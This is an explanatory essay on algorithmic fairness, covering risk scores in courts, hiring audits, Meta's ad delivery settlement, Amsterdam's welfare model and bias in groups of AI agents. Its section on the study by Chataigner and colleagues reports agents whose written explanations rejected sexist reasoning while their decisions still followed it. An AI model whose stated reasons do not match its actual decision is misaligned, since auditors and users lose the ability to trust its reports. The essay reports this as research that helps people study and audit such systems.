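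Decisions that are fair separately can also produce an unfair result when companies compete to reach the same person. Suppose a woman and a man are equally suited to an engineering job. An employer bids to show its advertisement to each of them 50% of the time. A seller of household goods bids for the woman's attention 80% of the time and the man's 20%, because she is much more likely to buy. The seller pays more, so its advertisement appears whenever both companies bid. The woman has a 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% chance of seeing the job, and the man has a 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% chance, even though each company followed the fairness rule for its own task. Dwork and Ilvento proved that whenever people differ in ways that matter to two tasks like these, some pair of individually fair advertisers will produce an unfair result, whatever rule the platform uses to choose between them when both bid.

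The platform could fix this by tossing a coin to decide which company can bid. Both people would then see the job advertisement 25% of the time. But the space would stay empty more often, because the company that wins the toss might not want it. The woman's chance of seeing any advertisement would fall from 90% to 65%, and the man's from 60% to 35%.

A cruder repair can hide the problem. If the employer notices that too few women see its advertisement and bids more for women in general, it may reach women without children but still be outbid for mothers by the seller of household goods, who values them most. Men and women then see the job at equal rates, but mothers rarely see it. The employer may be unable to detect this, since it probably has no data on who is a parent and the law may forbid it to collect such data.

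The order of decisions matters too. Suppose a company interviews people in the order they apply and hires the first who passes. If each person would have a 50% chance of passing, the first applicant has a 50% chance of getting the job and the fifth has about 3%. This favors people with friends at the company, who tend to hear about vacancies early. The company can remove their advantage by collecting all the applications and shuffling them before the interviews. If it has to decide on each applicant immediately, doesn't know how many will apply and can't rule out the worst possible order, no procedure can guarantee individual fairness.

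A system can also be fair when its components are unfair. A men's college and a women's college each reject all applicants of one sex, but if the colleges are equally good and admit equal shares of their applicants, neither sex is worse off. Dwork and Ilvento therefore conclude that testing components separately can't reliably show whether a system is fair. Their remedies are also formal, but apply to the platform or the admissions system rather than to one company's tool.

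### The same advice in two counties

An official who can overrule a tool adds another decision to the system. Suppose a tool recommends release before trial for 60% of defendants in both groups, in each of a state's two counties. Judges always detain a defendant when the tool recommends detention. When it recommends release, judges in county 1 follow it 90% of the time and judges in county 2 follow it 50% of the time, regardless of the defendant's group. The release rate is therefore 54% in county 1 and 30% in county 2. If 80% of group X's defendants and 20% of group Y's are in county 1, the statewide rates are

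group X: 0.8 × 54% + 0.2 × 30% = 49.2%

group Y: 0.2 × 54% + 0.8 × 30% = 34.8%.

The tool satisfies demographic parity and every judge treats the two groups alike, yet group X's release rate is 14.4 percentage points higher. This gap is weakly emergent. Examining the tool alone would not reveal it, but we can predict it exactly if we know where defendants live and how often judges follow the tool's advice.

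People could still disagree about whether the gap is unfair. The gap disappears if we compare defendants only with others in the same county. But someone detained in county 2 might object that a state owes its residents the same chance of liberty wherever they live. This objection is equally valid for members of X and Y, but more members of Y have reason to make it.

### What officials did with risk scores

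A 2011 Kentucky law made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. Legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied its effects using more than a million criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). In the first months, the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). But more than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, and Stevenson told the outlet that judges "were going back to their prior ways". The law produced only a small increase in the overall share of defendants released, while missed court dates and crime before trial also rose.

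White defendants benefited more than Black defendants. In a passage Narayanan quotes, Stevenson attributes this to regional differences, not to the tool being more biased than the judges. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did. Once she accounted for regional trends, she found no effect on racial disparities in detention.

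Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), another study of the Kentucky law, found this regional pattern. It also found that the same judges were more likely to override a recommendation against money bail when a moderate-risk defendant was Black than when a similar defendant was white. The two-county example leaves out this kind of unequal treatment. Kentucky also changed the rules for setting bail when it made the scores mandatory, so these studies measure the effect of the whole reform rather than of the scores alone.

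In Virginia, judges receive risk scores when they sentence people for certain felonies. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines what happened after the state adopted the scores. Judges responded to the scores. An earlier version of the paper reports that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores shorter ones, although judges seemed to use the scores less over time. But Stevenson and Doleac detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

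Part of the explanation is that judges consistently departed from the advice by being lenient towards young defendants, who are statistically more likely to reoffend and so tend to get high scores. Courts have long given young people lighter sentences because they consider them less blameworthy. This leniency looks like an error if the only goal is prediction, but the judges may have had a goal that the tool leaves out. A designer who made them follow the scores would be settling a dispute about punishment in a way that led to harsher sentences for young defendants.

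Judges also differed from one another. *Judging Risk*, which combines Virginia sentencing data with a survey of judges, found that their use of the scores was "highly variable" and their opinions of risk assessment were divided. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes a sociologist's interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, which suggest one reason. In pretrial hearings, these judges invoked scores selectively to make punitive decisions look legitimate. They had to get through heavy caseloads, protect the public, impose the least restrictive conditions and withstand public scrutiny, and a score could help them defend a decision. A tool that judges cite only when it suits them may have little effect on whom they detain, even if its error rates are equal.

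Discretion can also reduce a disparity. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect see an algorithm's estimate of how likely the child is to end up in foster care. They then decide whether to "screen in" the call for investigation. Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues analysed four years of these decisions and interviewed the workers for *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). They found that the gap between the screen-in rates of Black and white children would have been 20% if the algorithm had decided alone, and that the workers' decisions reduced it to 9%.

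In interviews, workers said they considered the whole situation and adjusted for what they thought the tool got wrong. For example, a long history with government agencies may count against a family in a score built from public records, but a worker can ask whether the present allegation is serious. The figure for the algorithm alone is a reconstruction, since the county never let the algorithm decide, and a smaller gap doesn't prove that the workers investigated the right families. But an auditor who looked only at the scores would have overestimated the disparity in who faced an investigation.

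### Experiments with people and AI advice

Field studies can rarely show what the same official would have done without an algorithm's advice. Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested the effect of such advice in an online experiment with several hundred people, reported in *Disparate Interactions* (2019). Each participant read short profiles of real defendants, including their race, and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Some participants also saw an algorithm's estimate.

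With the advice, people predicted better than they did unaided but worse than the algorithm alone. They also couldn't accurately judge their own performance or the algorithm's. When the algorithm's estimate was higher than people's unaided estimates, it raised their predictions about 26% more for Black defendants than for white ones. Green and Chen call this a "disparate interaction". It can occur even if the tool gives the same score to Black and white defendants with the same record, because the difference arises in how people respond to the score. An employer or court could measure it only by comparing people's decisions with and without the advice.

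In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose three of five candidates to interview for each of several jobs. Two were white men, two were equally qualified Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and the fifth was a less qualified candidate included to disguise the study's purpose. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about equal rates. When simulated AI recommendations favoured one race, participants tended to favour the same race, whether white or non-white. When the bias was severe, they followed the recommendations about 90% of the time.

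These participants were roughly fair on their own, so the study is evidence against assuming that a fair-minded human reviewer will correct a biased tool. Bias in their choices fell by 13% when, before choosing, they took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly someone connects a group with good or bad qualities. This improvement was modest compared with the effect of the advice.

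The contrast with Allegheny County may come from differences in the people and the setting. The call workers were professionals who had used their tool for years, knew some of its weaknesses and had information it lacked. The online participants were new to their tool and were judging strangers their choices would not affect. No study here varied these conditions one at a time, so this explanation is a guess. A regulator who requires human review would need to measure what the reviewers do, because reviewers removed part of a disparity in one setting and passed it on in another.

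### When decisions change the people

Even a tool that officials follow exactly can have unexpected effects over time, because decisions made now change the people it assesses later. In the lending model from Liu and colleagues, repaying a loan adds 75 points to a credit score and defaulting removes 150. A hypothetical bank illustrates how much harm demographic parity can do in this model.

| Chance of repaying | People in group A | People in group B |
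|---|---|---|
| 90% | 300 | 10 |
| 75% | 0 | 10 |
| 40% | 200 | 80 |
| Total | 500 | 100 |

The bank earns £1 on each repaid loan and loses £4 on each default, so it prefers to lend only to people with a 90% chance of repaying. It would lend to 60% of group A and 10% of group B. A borrower's score rises by 75 points on repayment and falls by 150 on default, so borrowers would gain 0.9 × 75 − 0.1 × 150 = 52.5 points on average. This would raise the average score across all of group B by about 5 points.

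Now suppose the law requires equal lending rates. The bank could lend to 10% of each group, but it would give up most of its profit from group A, which is five times as large. It profits most by raising B's rate to match A's 60%. It then lends to 40 people in group B who have only a 40% chance of repaying, and each of them can expect to lose 60 points. The average score in group B falls by about 17 points, although the bank obeys the criterion.

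A smaller increase would have helped. If the bank lent only to the 20 people in group B with at least a 75% chance of repaying, the group's average would rise by about 7 points, more than with no rule. Liu and colleagues suggest directly maximising the improvement in the disadvantaged group's scores, subject to a limit on the bank's lost profit. They point out that, unlike the ordinary criteria, this requires a good model of how loans affect people.

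They also ran simulations with a sample of about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003, setting the population at 18% Black and 82% white. When a default cost the bank four times as much as a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the expected scores of Black borrowers, but lending at equal rates to Black and white people who would repay did not. When a default cost ten times as much, neither rule lowered their scores. A bank facing such losses lends to very few people, so equalising the rates doesn't lead it to lend to people who are likely to default.

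But equal treatment of those who would repay isn't always safer. Liu and colleagues proved that either rule can improve or damage a group's scores, depending on the population. Their model covers only one round of lending and assumes that being refused a loan doesn't lower a person's score. They also found that demographic parity is less likely to do damage if the bank has been underestimating the disadvantaged group's ability to repay, since some of the extra loans then go to people who can repay. A regulator would have to know whether the bank's estimates were accurate before predicting the rule's effect.

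### Models without a fixed use

A bank knows that its tool will assess loans, but companies that make large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, sell the same model to people who will use it to sort job applications, summarise medical notes or write advertisements. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) that existing formal definitions of fairness either don't extend logically to such a model or aren't feasible to apply.

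A fairness criterion such as equal error rates requires an outcome to predict, a group of people to predict it for and a decision that counts as positive. A lender can specify all three, but a model that answers any question has no single outcome or population. Its maker could test many combinations of uses, groups and countries, but not all of them. Hiding people's race or sex from the model is also difficult, because ordinary writing is full of clues such as names, schools and clubs.

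The argument by Anthis and colleagues mainly affects a language model's maker, who can't honestly certify the model as fair for every purpose a customer might find. Despite its title, the paper leaves open whether a particular use can be fair. A hospital that uses a model to rank patients could still define the outcome, choose a criterion and test the results. The paper recommends evaluation in particular contexts, along with standards for what developers are responsible for.

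The maker also can't solve the problem by training the model to treat all groups alike. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that some questions have different correct answers for different groups. The American military draft applies to men but not women, for instance, so a model that gives the same answer for both is wrong about the law. In other cases the difference depends on a judgement about harm. Calling a Muslim person a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one, because it draws on a stereotype.

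Wang and colleagues tested whether ten models recognise such differences, using 16,000 questions across eight scenarios. They separate questions of fact from questions of value because a wrong answer about the draft needs a different remedy from a disputed judgement about insults. They found that difference awareness is a distinct dimension of fairness, and that existing methods of reducing bias may backfire. A setting that makes a model safer for screening job applications, where it should usually ignore sex, could make it worse for medicine, where sex often matters.

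A later paper, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), offers a different explanation for why models do badly on these questions. It suggests that models may be able to recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because that rule is easier to apply. Asking models first to identify any differences that matter in the context, and then to decide, improved performance across four benchmarks and ten models. If this explanation is right, a company that builds a product on a model can make the product's answers more or less fair by how it organises the questions, without changing the model.

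### Groups of AI agents

Companies also connect several language models, each called an agent, so that they can divide up a task or check one another's work. Researchers can rerun a group of agents thousands of times, which makes it convenient for testing whether a system can be unfair even when none of its parts seems to be.

The best-known experiment is in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), which *Science Advances* published in 2025. In each trial, 24 copies of a model met in random pairs. Each agent in a pair chose a letter from a list of ten, and both gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent's memory held only its last five meetings, and it had no information that a larger population existed. Even so, the whole population soon settled on one letter.

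If the agents had no preferences, each letter should have won equally often, but some won much more often. This happened even with models whose first choices, made before they had any memories, showed no significant preference. Ashery and colleagues then reduced the list to two letters to trace the cause. In one case, agents that matched their partner in the first meeting nearly always kept their letter, and those that didn't match nearly always switched. A preference appeared by the third meeting. After one history of two meetings, agents chose M about 85% of the time, but after the mirror-image history they chose Q only 45% of the time.

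The agents were therefore unbiased only in that they showed no preference when they had no history. A tester could have found the asymmetry without running a population by giving a single agent many invented histories, though the tester might not have known which histories to try. The collective bias is weakly emergent, and much of it comes from features of the individual agents that a simple test misses. It is also a preference between letters, so the experiment shows how a collective bias can form but does not show that groups of agents discriminate against people.

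Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, used more realistic decisions. They built 20 groups of three different models, which debated whether a person was a good credit risk or earned more than $50,000 a year. One measure was the gap between a system's accuracy for men and for women. The table shows results for three groups on the income task, with two ways of organising the debate.

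| | Gaps of the three models alone | Gaps of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10.9, 10.8 and 11.5 points | 13.3 and 13.6 points |
| Group 2 | 9.5, 10.8 and 10.9 points | 9.2 and 7.7 points |
| Group 3 | 10.9, 15.8 and 8.0 points | 8.0 and 9.9 points |

The first group was less even-handed than any of its members, and the second was more even-handed than any of its members. Across all the simulations, the typical group had a slightly smaller accuracy gap than its members, but a few had much larger gaps. At the 95th percentile, the gap was 38% larger on the income task and 45% larger on the credit task. Madigan and colleagues conclude that nobody can infer a group's bias from the bias of its members.

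The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The income test used only 488 people, so a handful of decisions could change the accuracy gap by two points. The largest increases, about tenfold on some measures of bias, are also hard to interpret because a gap that starts near zero can grow tenfold and still be small. Still, a bank that planned to use one of these groups would have good reason to test the group as a whole.

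### How the connections matter

How agents pass information to one another seems to affect the result. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) gave agents 70 dilemmas, such as who should get priority for an organ transplant, with three candidates of different ages, sexes and races. Each agent divided 100% among the candidates and explained its choice to the agents after it. In a chain of four agents, the divisions became steadily more lopsided. An early agent might give the candidates 60%, 20% and 20%, and a later one might give them 70%, 20% and 10%. Neither giving the agents different professions or roles nor connecting them in more elaborate ways stopped this.

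Li and colleagues treat any departure from an equal division as bias, which is questionable. If one patient needs the organ more, agents that discuss the case should become more confident in choosing that patient. An unequal division is only a reason to check whether the system favours particular groups. The more worrying finding is that the systems tended to favour younger people, women and Black people, even when the individual models seemed nearly neutral.

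Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Corrupting Ties*. They connected five copies of a model in various ways and gave them records from three data sets, including COMPAS. Then they secretly replaced the answers of one or more copies with openly sexist ones, such as a statement that a candidate can't earn much because she is a woman. They compared each run with an identical one without the replacement to count how many later decisions changed.

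In a chain, where each agent sees only the previous agent's answer, replacing the second agent's answer changed 32% of the third agent's decisions with the most susceptible model. The gap between men's and women's true positive rates grew by as much as 70 percentage points. When every agent saw all the others' answers and the group decided by majority vote, the effects stayed small until the researchers had corrupted four of the five agents. In a star-shaped group, where a central agent consults four others, corrupting the centre had a far larger effect than corrupting one to three of the others.

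These results may be compatible with those of Li and colleagues, who found that dense connections didn't help, because the two studies measured different things. Agents that see all of one another's answers may become more confident together and still outvote a single corrupted member. Chataigner and colleagues used fairly small models and very explicit sexism, and subtler bias might spread differently.

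In one chain, the replacement reversed up to 20% of the final decisions but barely changed the gap in true positive rates, because the reversals largely cancelled out between the groups. An auditor who checked only that gap would have called the system stable. Auditors could not have relied on the agents' written explanations either. Some agents explicitly rejected the sexist reasoning but still changed their decision to match it, by dismissing evidence about a woman's education or investments that they had previously found sufficient.

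Interaction can also make a decision fairer. Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, had two agents negotiate how to allocate intensive-care beds, ventilators, medicines and nursing time among eight hospital patients. One agent received documents about an ethical theory, such as the view that the worst-off should come first. In some trials, the other was told to favour certain demographic groups over medical need. After three rounds of argument, the final allocation could satisfy fairness criteria that neither agent would have met alone. The agent with the ethical theory usually reduced the other's bias without eliminating it.

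Chaki and colleagues describe fairness as an emergent property of the negotiation, but they measured it by applying six formulas, one for each ethical theory, to the final allocation. They also argue from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem that no form of debate can guarantee a fair outcome. That theorem concerns rules for combining people's rankings into a single ranking, so it applies only loosely to two agents bargaining over beds. The more direct obstacle is that the six theories recommend different allocations, so a hospital would have to decide which of the theories the agents should satisfy.

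A company can test a group of agents as a whole more easily than a state can test its courts. It can run the same thousand applications through the group, change one agent or one connection, and run them again the same afternoon. Once a recruiter starts reading the group's recommendations, the company also has to study the recruiter, whose memory it can't reset between trials.

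## What happened when fairness definitions were put into force

An organisation that adopts a fairness criterion still has to choose which decisions to count, whose records to use and what to do about a bad result. These choices were very different in the five cases below.

| Case | Requirement | Who measures it | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pymetrics, a hiring-software company | Impact ratio of at least 0.8 | The company | The company tries to correct the model |
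| New York City's Local Law 144 | Publish impact ratios every year, with no minimum | An auditor independent of the employer and vendor | Nothing under that law |
| Meta's housing advertisements in the US | Most ads reach an audience similar to the eligible one | Meta, with an outside reviewer | A court can enforce the agreement |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Needless welfare investigations fall evenly on different groups | The city | The city can drop the model |
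| Draft European standard prEN 18283 | Limits that the developer chooses and justifies | Usually the developer | The developer hasn't shown that its system is acceptable |

### One ratio at two levels

Pymetrics screened job applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability, trust and willingness to take risks. For each job, it trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 of the employer's current staff from those of random people in its database. The model scored every applicant from 0 to 1, and Pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. Employers were unlikely to consider anyone else, since each position attracted about 2,400 applications on average.

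The company accepted the four-fifths rule as its standard and aimed to remove bias from every model. Its researchers compared selection rates across all applicants and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under the rule.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed the company's records under terms that gave it no veto over their findings. The records cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. When they pooled all the applications, the researchers agreed with the company. Its models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people and 52.5% of those from Black people, the lowest rate among the four largest groups, which gives an impact ratio of 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90.

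But American guidelines apply the ratio to each job separately, and an average over many jobs can hide a problem in one of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each kind of job. The tool recommends 60 Black and 50 white applicants for warehouse jobs, and 30 Black and 50 white applicants for finance jobs. The pooled impact ratio is 45% / 50% = 0.90, but the ratio for finance jobs is 0.60.

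Bommasani and colleagues therefore recalculated the ratio for each position with enough data. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Because some of the several hundred positions would fail the test by chance, they also applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
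|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact, uncorrected | 17.6% | 8.5% |
| Positions with adverse impact, corrected | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most selected one | 11,513 | 29,320 |

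The last four rows use the corrected results. Grouping positions by broad occupation still hid nearly all of these gaps. The combined ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

The formula was the same each time, so the case suggests that a specification has to state which decisions to pool. It is poor evidence that the impact ratio can't detect discrimination. The researchers couldn't choose which decisions to pool from the formula alone. They also had to know that the rule exists to catch an employer discriminating in a particular job.

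About 60% of applicants did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect their figures to understate the total harm, because they couldn't count those applicants or test positions where too few people reported their race. But the rates could be too high or too low if people who report their race do better or worse at the games than people who don't. The records end in 2022 and contain recommendations rather than job offers. They can't show whether the games predicted good work, or whether an employer broke the law, because the employer may have been able to justify the adverse impact.

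### One vendor, many rejections

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Bommasani and colleagues examined whether this leads to the same people being rejected everywhere, which auditing each position separately can't reveal. They found that 10% of people who applied to four positions received no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied to ten.

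If every position independently rejected 42% of applicants, roughly the average here, the figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline, based on each position's actual rejection rate, and still found significantly more people rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce.

One likely cause is that pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, and 12 of its games were the same for every job. Someone who played badly once therefore took those results into every application during that period. At least 42 models also served more than one company, so an applicant to two companies that shared a model could receive the same score from both, though this rarely happened.

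For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The number of applicants rejected everywhere they applied was close to what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is imperfect because those applications were for entry-level jobs, and the researchers had to treat similar invented résumés as one person's.

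To test whether people rejected everywhere had applied for jobs that didn't suit them, Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, including those for jobs they had never sought. Every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 models. But if people applied only to jobs connected to their actual choices through other applicants, they would need 25 applications to have a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

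Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that critics have overstated the harm. Suppose 90 employers each hire one of 100 candidates and rank them all with the same algorithm. The runner-up at one employer can still get the next job, because the top candidate has already been hired. Ten people end up without a job, the same number as if each employer used its own algorithm. Using different algorithms can also exclude a candidate whom all 90 rank second, if each ranks a different person first.

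Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that monoculture is necessarily worse for disadvantaged groups. If every available algorithm put some group at the bottom, a shared algorithm would be more likely to exclude an entire group. If none did, a shared algorithm could not exclude a whole group, but a mixture of algorithms still could by accident. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when outcomes depend on a single algorithm. The pymetrics study offers some support, since researchers could test hundreds of positions only because one vendor had the records.

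Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a shared algorithm wastes information. Different algorithms may detect different strengths in candidates, and a single one may keep selecting familiar types of people, so no one learns how others would perform. They say an employer could in principle combine many algorithms into one, but are unsure whether this is practical.

Their argument is a good reply to the claim that monoculture creates unemployment. With more varied vendors, more people would get at least one pymetrics-style recommendation, but they would be competing for the same number of jobs. The argument is less convincing as a reply to the individual who played badly that afternoon. Kathleen Creel, one of the pymetrics researchers, argues that people shut out everywhere could reasonably reject the arrangement if an easy alternative, such as some random selection, would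 reduce such exclusion. Hedden and Raghavan answer that passing a screening test is of little use to someone who doesn't get the job. But the applicant may be complaining instead that ten applications gave her little more than one assessment.

### An audit with no pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to measure impact ratios but doesn't set a figure they must reach. It covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An independent auditor must have tested the software within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, confirms that the law requires no specific action if the results are bad, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

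For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. Including combinations prevents the simplest kind of fairness gerrymandering. For a tool that scores people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. In both cases, the auditor then calculates the impact ratios.

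Comparing the shares of men and women who score above the median can hide a gap in who gets interviews. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The employer interviews the 20 highest scorers, 16 men and 4 women. The audit reports an impact ratio of 1, but the ratio for interviews is 0.25. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) studied all 116 audits they could find by November 2024 and criticised the reliance on measures that don't reflect how employers use their tools.

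They also found that missing data could often change the conclusion. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and another 40 applicants, none selected, don't report their sex. Leaving out the 40 gives an impact ratio of 0.90. If they were all women, the true ratio would be about 0.64. DCWP doesn't allow auditors to infer or estimate the missing information, but it requires the summary to include the number of people whose category is unknown.

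The city's rules also allow the kind of pooling that hid the problem at pymetrics. An auditor may combine records from several employers that use the same tool, even if those employers were hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own records or is using the tool for the first time. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors test each position separately.

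Few employers published an audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The researchers could not conclude that the other 373 had broken the law, because some may not have used such software and others may have decided that the law didn't cover them. Under the city's definition, a tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could therefore buy the same tool and have different duties because one gives the score slightly more weight than the interview.

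Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance", and it affects how we should read the published results. According to Gerchick and colleagues, 96% of the impact ratios in the audits that Wright's team collected were above 0.8. Most tools may pass the four-fifths rule, but employers with worse results also had a reason to keep them private. The researchers put the maximum fines for not publishing at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more.

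The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, who work for a company that sells audits, give details in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCWP had checked 32 companies that had published audits and found very few problems. The comptroller's staff identified 17 potential violations at the same companies, including problems with the auditors' independence and methods. Most of the staff's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached DCWP, and one operator told the caller to complain to the employer.

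Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving DCWP no power to investigate proactively. The comptroller concluded that DCWP had this power but rarely used it. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked resources. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violators without a complaint. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert from the law firm WilmerHale, predicts that DCWP will enforce more aggressively under a new commissioner, though the prediction is about DCWP's work in general.

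The law has produced more audits, and researchers have used them to find weaknesses in its method. The audits don't show whether hiring became less discriminatory, because there are no comparable figures from before the law and most employers have published nothing since. The impact ratio may also lose some of its influence, because the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Employers can still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII, and New York's auditors must still calculate the ratio because the city has its own rules.

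### Evening out who sees an advertisement

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, over discrimination in housing advertisements and settled the same day. Advertisers choose a target audience, but Meta's software decides who within it sees the ad. The department alleged that this software relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex. In the settlement, Meta agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System, under court supervision until June 2026.

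"Variance" here means the difference in demographic makeup between the people who could have seen an ad and those who did. If women are 50% of the eligible audience but receive 62% of the impressions (the times the ad appears on someone's screen), the variance for sex is 12 percentage points. In January 2023 the parties agreed that, by the end of that year, the variance should be no more than 10 points for sex in 91.7% of the covered housing ads and for estimated race or ethnicity in 81.0% of them.

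While an ad is running, the system repeatedly compares its actual audience with the eligible one. If women are seeing the ad too often, the system changes how much it bids to show the ad to different people. Most users haven't told Meta their race, so the company estimates racial proportions from surnames and locations, and adds random noise to protect privacy. These estimates, which New York forbids its auditors to make, let Meta correct an ad's audience despite the missing data, but the results depend on how good the estimates are.

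Basileal Imana, Zeyu Shen, John Heidemann and Aleksandra Korolova evaluated the settlement in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) by running real ads with only the tools available to an ordinary advertiser. The system reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people.

They also found that Meta could meet the agreed targets without giving people much better access to housing ads. The settlement counts impressions rather than people. If 500 men see an ad once each and 100 women see it five times each, men and women receive equal numbers of impressions, but five times as many men have learned about the home. Meta could also meet the targets by levelling down, so that an ad that used to reach 1,000 men and 500 women now reaches 400 of each. Because the targets cover a share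 of ads, regardless of how many people each ad reaches, Meta could apply the system only to small advertisers.

Outsiders could find these weaknesses in the specification because the parties had published it. Imana and colleagues also tested a simpler method that reached more people in every group and cost advertisers less, so reducing variance did not require the extra cost. Their experiments can't show whether anyone found a better home, or how the system affected the full range of ads on the platform.

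European regulators have faced a similar problem with Facebook's job ads. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, which placed ads in France without targeting either sex. Women made up 93% of the people who saw an ad for preschool teachers but 6% of those who saw one for mechanics. If half the eligible users were women, the variances would be 43 and 44 points. In 2025, a Dutch human rights body and the French equalities regulator both found Facebook's delivery of job ads discriminatory. Meta had argued that its algorithms are simply designed to reach the people most interested in an ad, and it rejected the French ruling.

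That argument is about which group an ad's audience should be compared with. The American settlement required Meta to compare the audience with everyone eligible to see the ad, so Meta could not use differences in interest to justify a large gap. If Meta had been allowed to compare the audience with everyone likely to click, the same ads might have shown almost no gap.

### The welfare model that Amsterdam stopped

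Amsterdam tested a fairness criterion in a live pilot and then dropped the model. The city wanted its Smart Check software to identify which welfare applications needed closer investigation. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, follows the project from design to cancellation.

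The developers took many of the precautions that researchers recommend. They chose a model whose workings people could inspect, and limited it to 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims. They left out sex, age and nationality. The city consulted outside experts and a council that represents welfare recipients, and tested the model for bias before using it.

The city's main fairness requirement was that the burden of needless investigations, which can be stressful and intrusive, should fall evenly on different groups. In the terms used for COMPAS, a false positive was someone the model flagged who had made no significant error in their application.

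Leaving out nationality didn't prevent bias. In early tests, the model wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than other applicants. The developers then changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases during training, and the disparity in their tests largely disappeared.

In 2023 the city ran a pilot on new applications. The model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot, and the city went back to having caseworkers choose which applications to investigate.

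Correcting a model on past cases guarantees little about new ones if the applicants differ. The pilot was also fairly small, which makes gaps between groups hard to interpret. For example, if a model wrongly flags 40 of 200 honest women and 30 of 200 honest men, the rates are 20% and 15%, but the gap could easily be chance. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the reversal came from the correction, how much from changes in who applied, and how much from chance.

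Writing down the criterion still helped the city recognise that the project had failed, because officials knew in advance which errors mattered and had a reason to check them during the pilot. If the city had made only a vague promise to treat applicants fairly, officials could more easily have declared the project a success.

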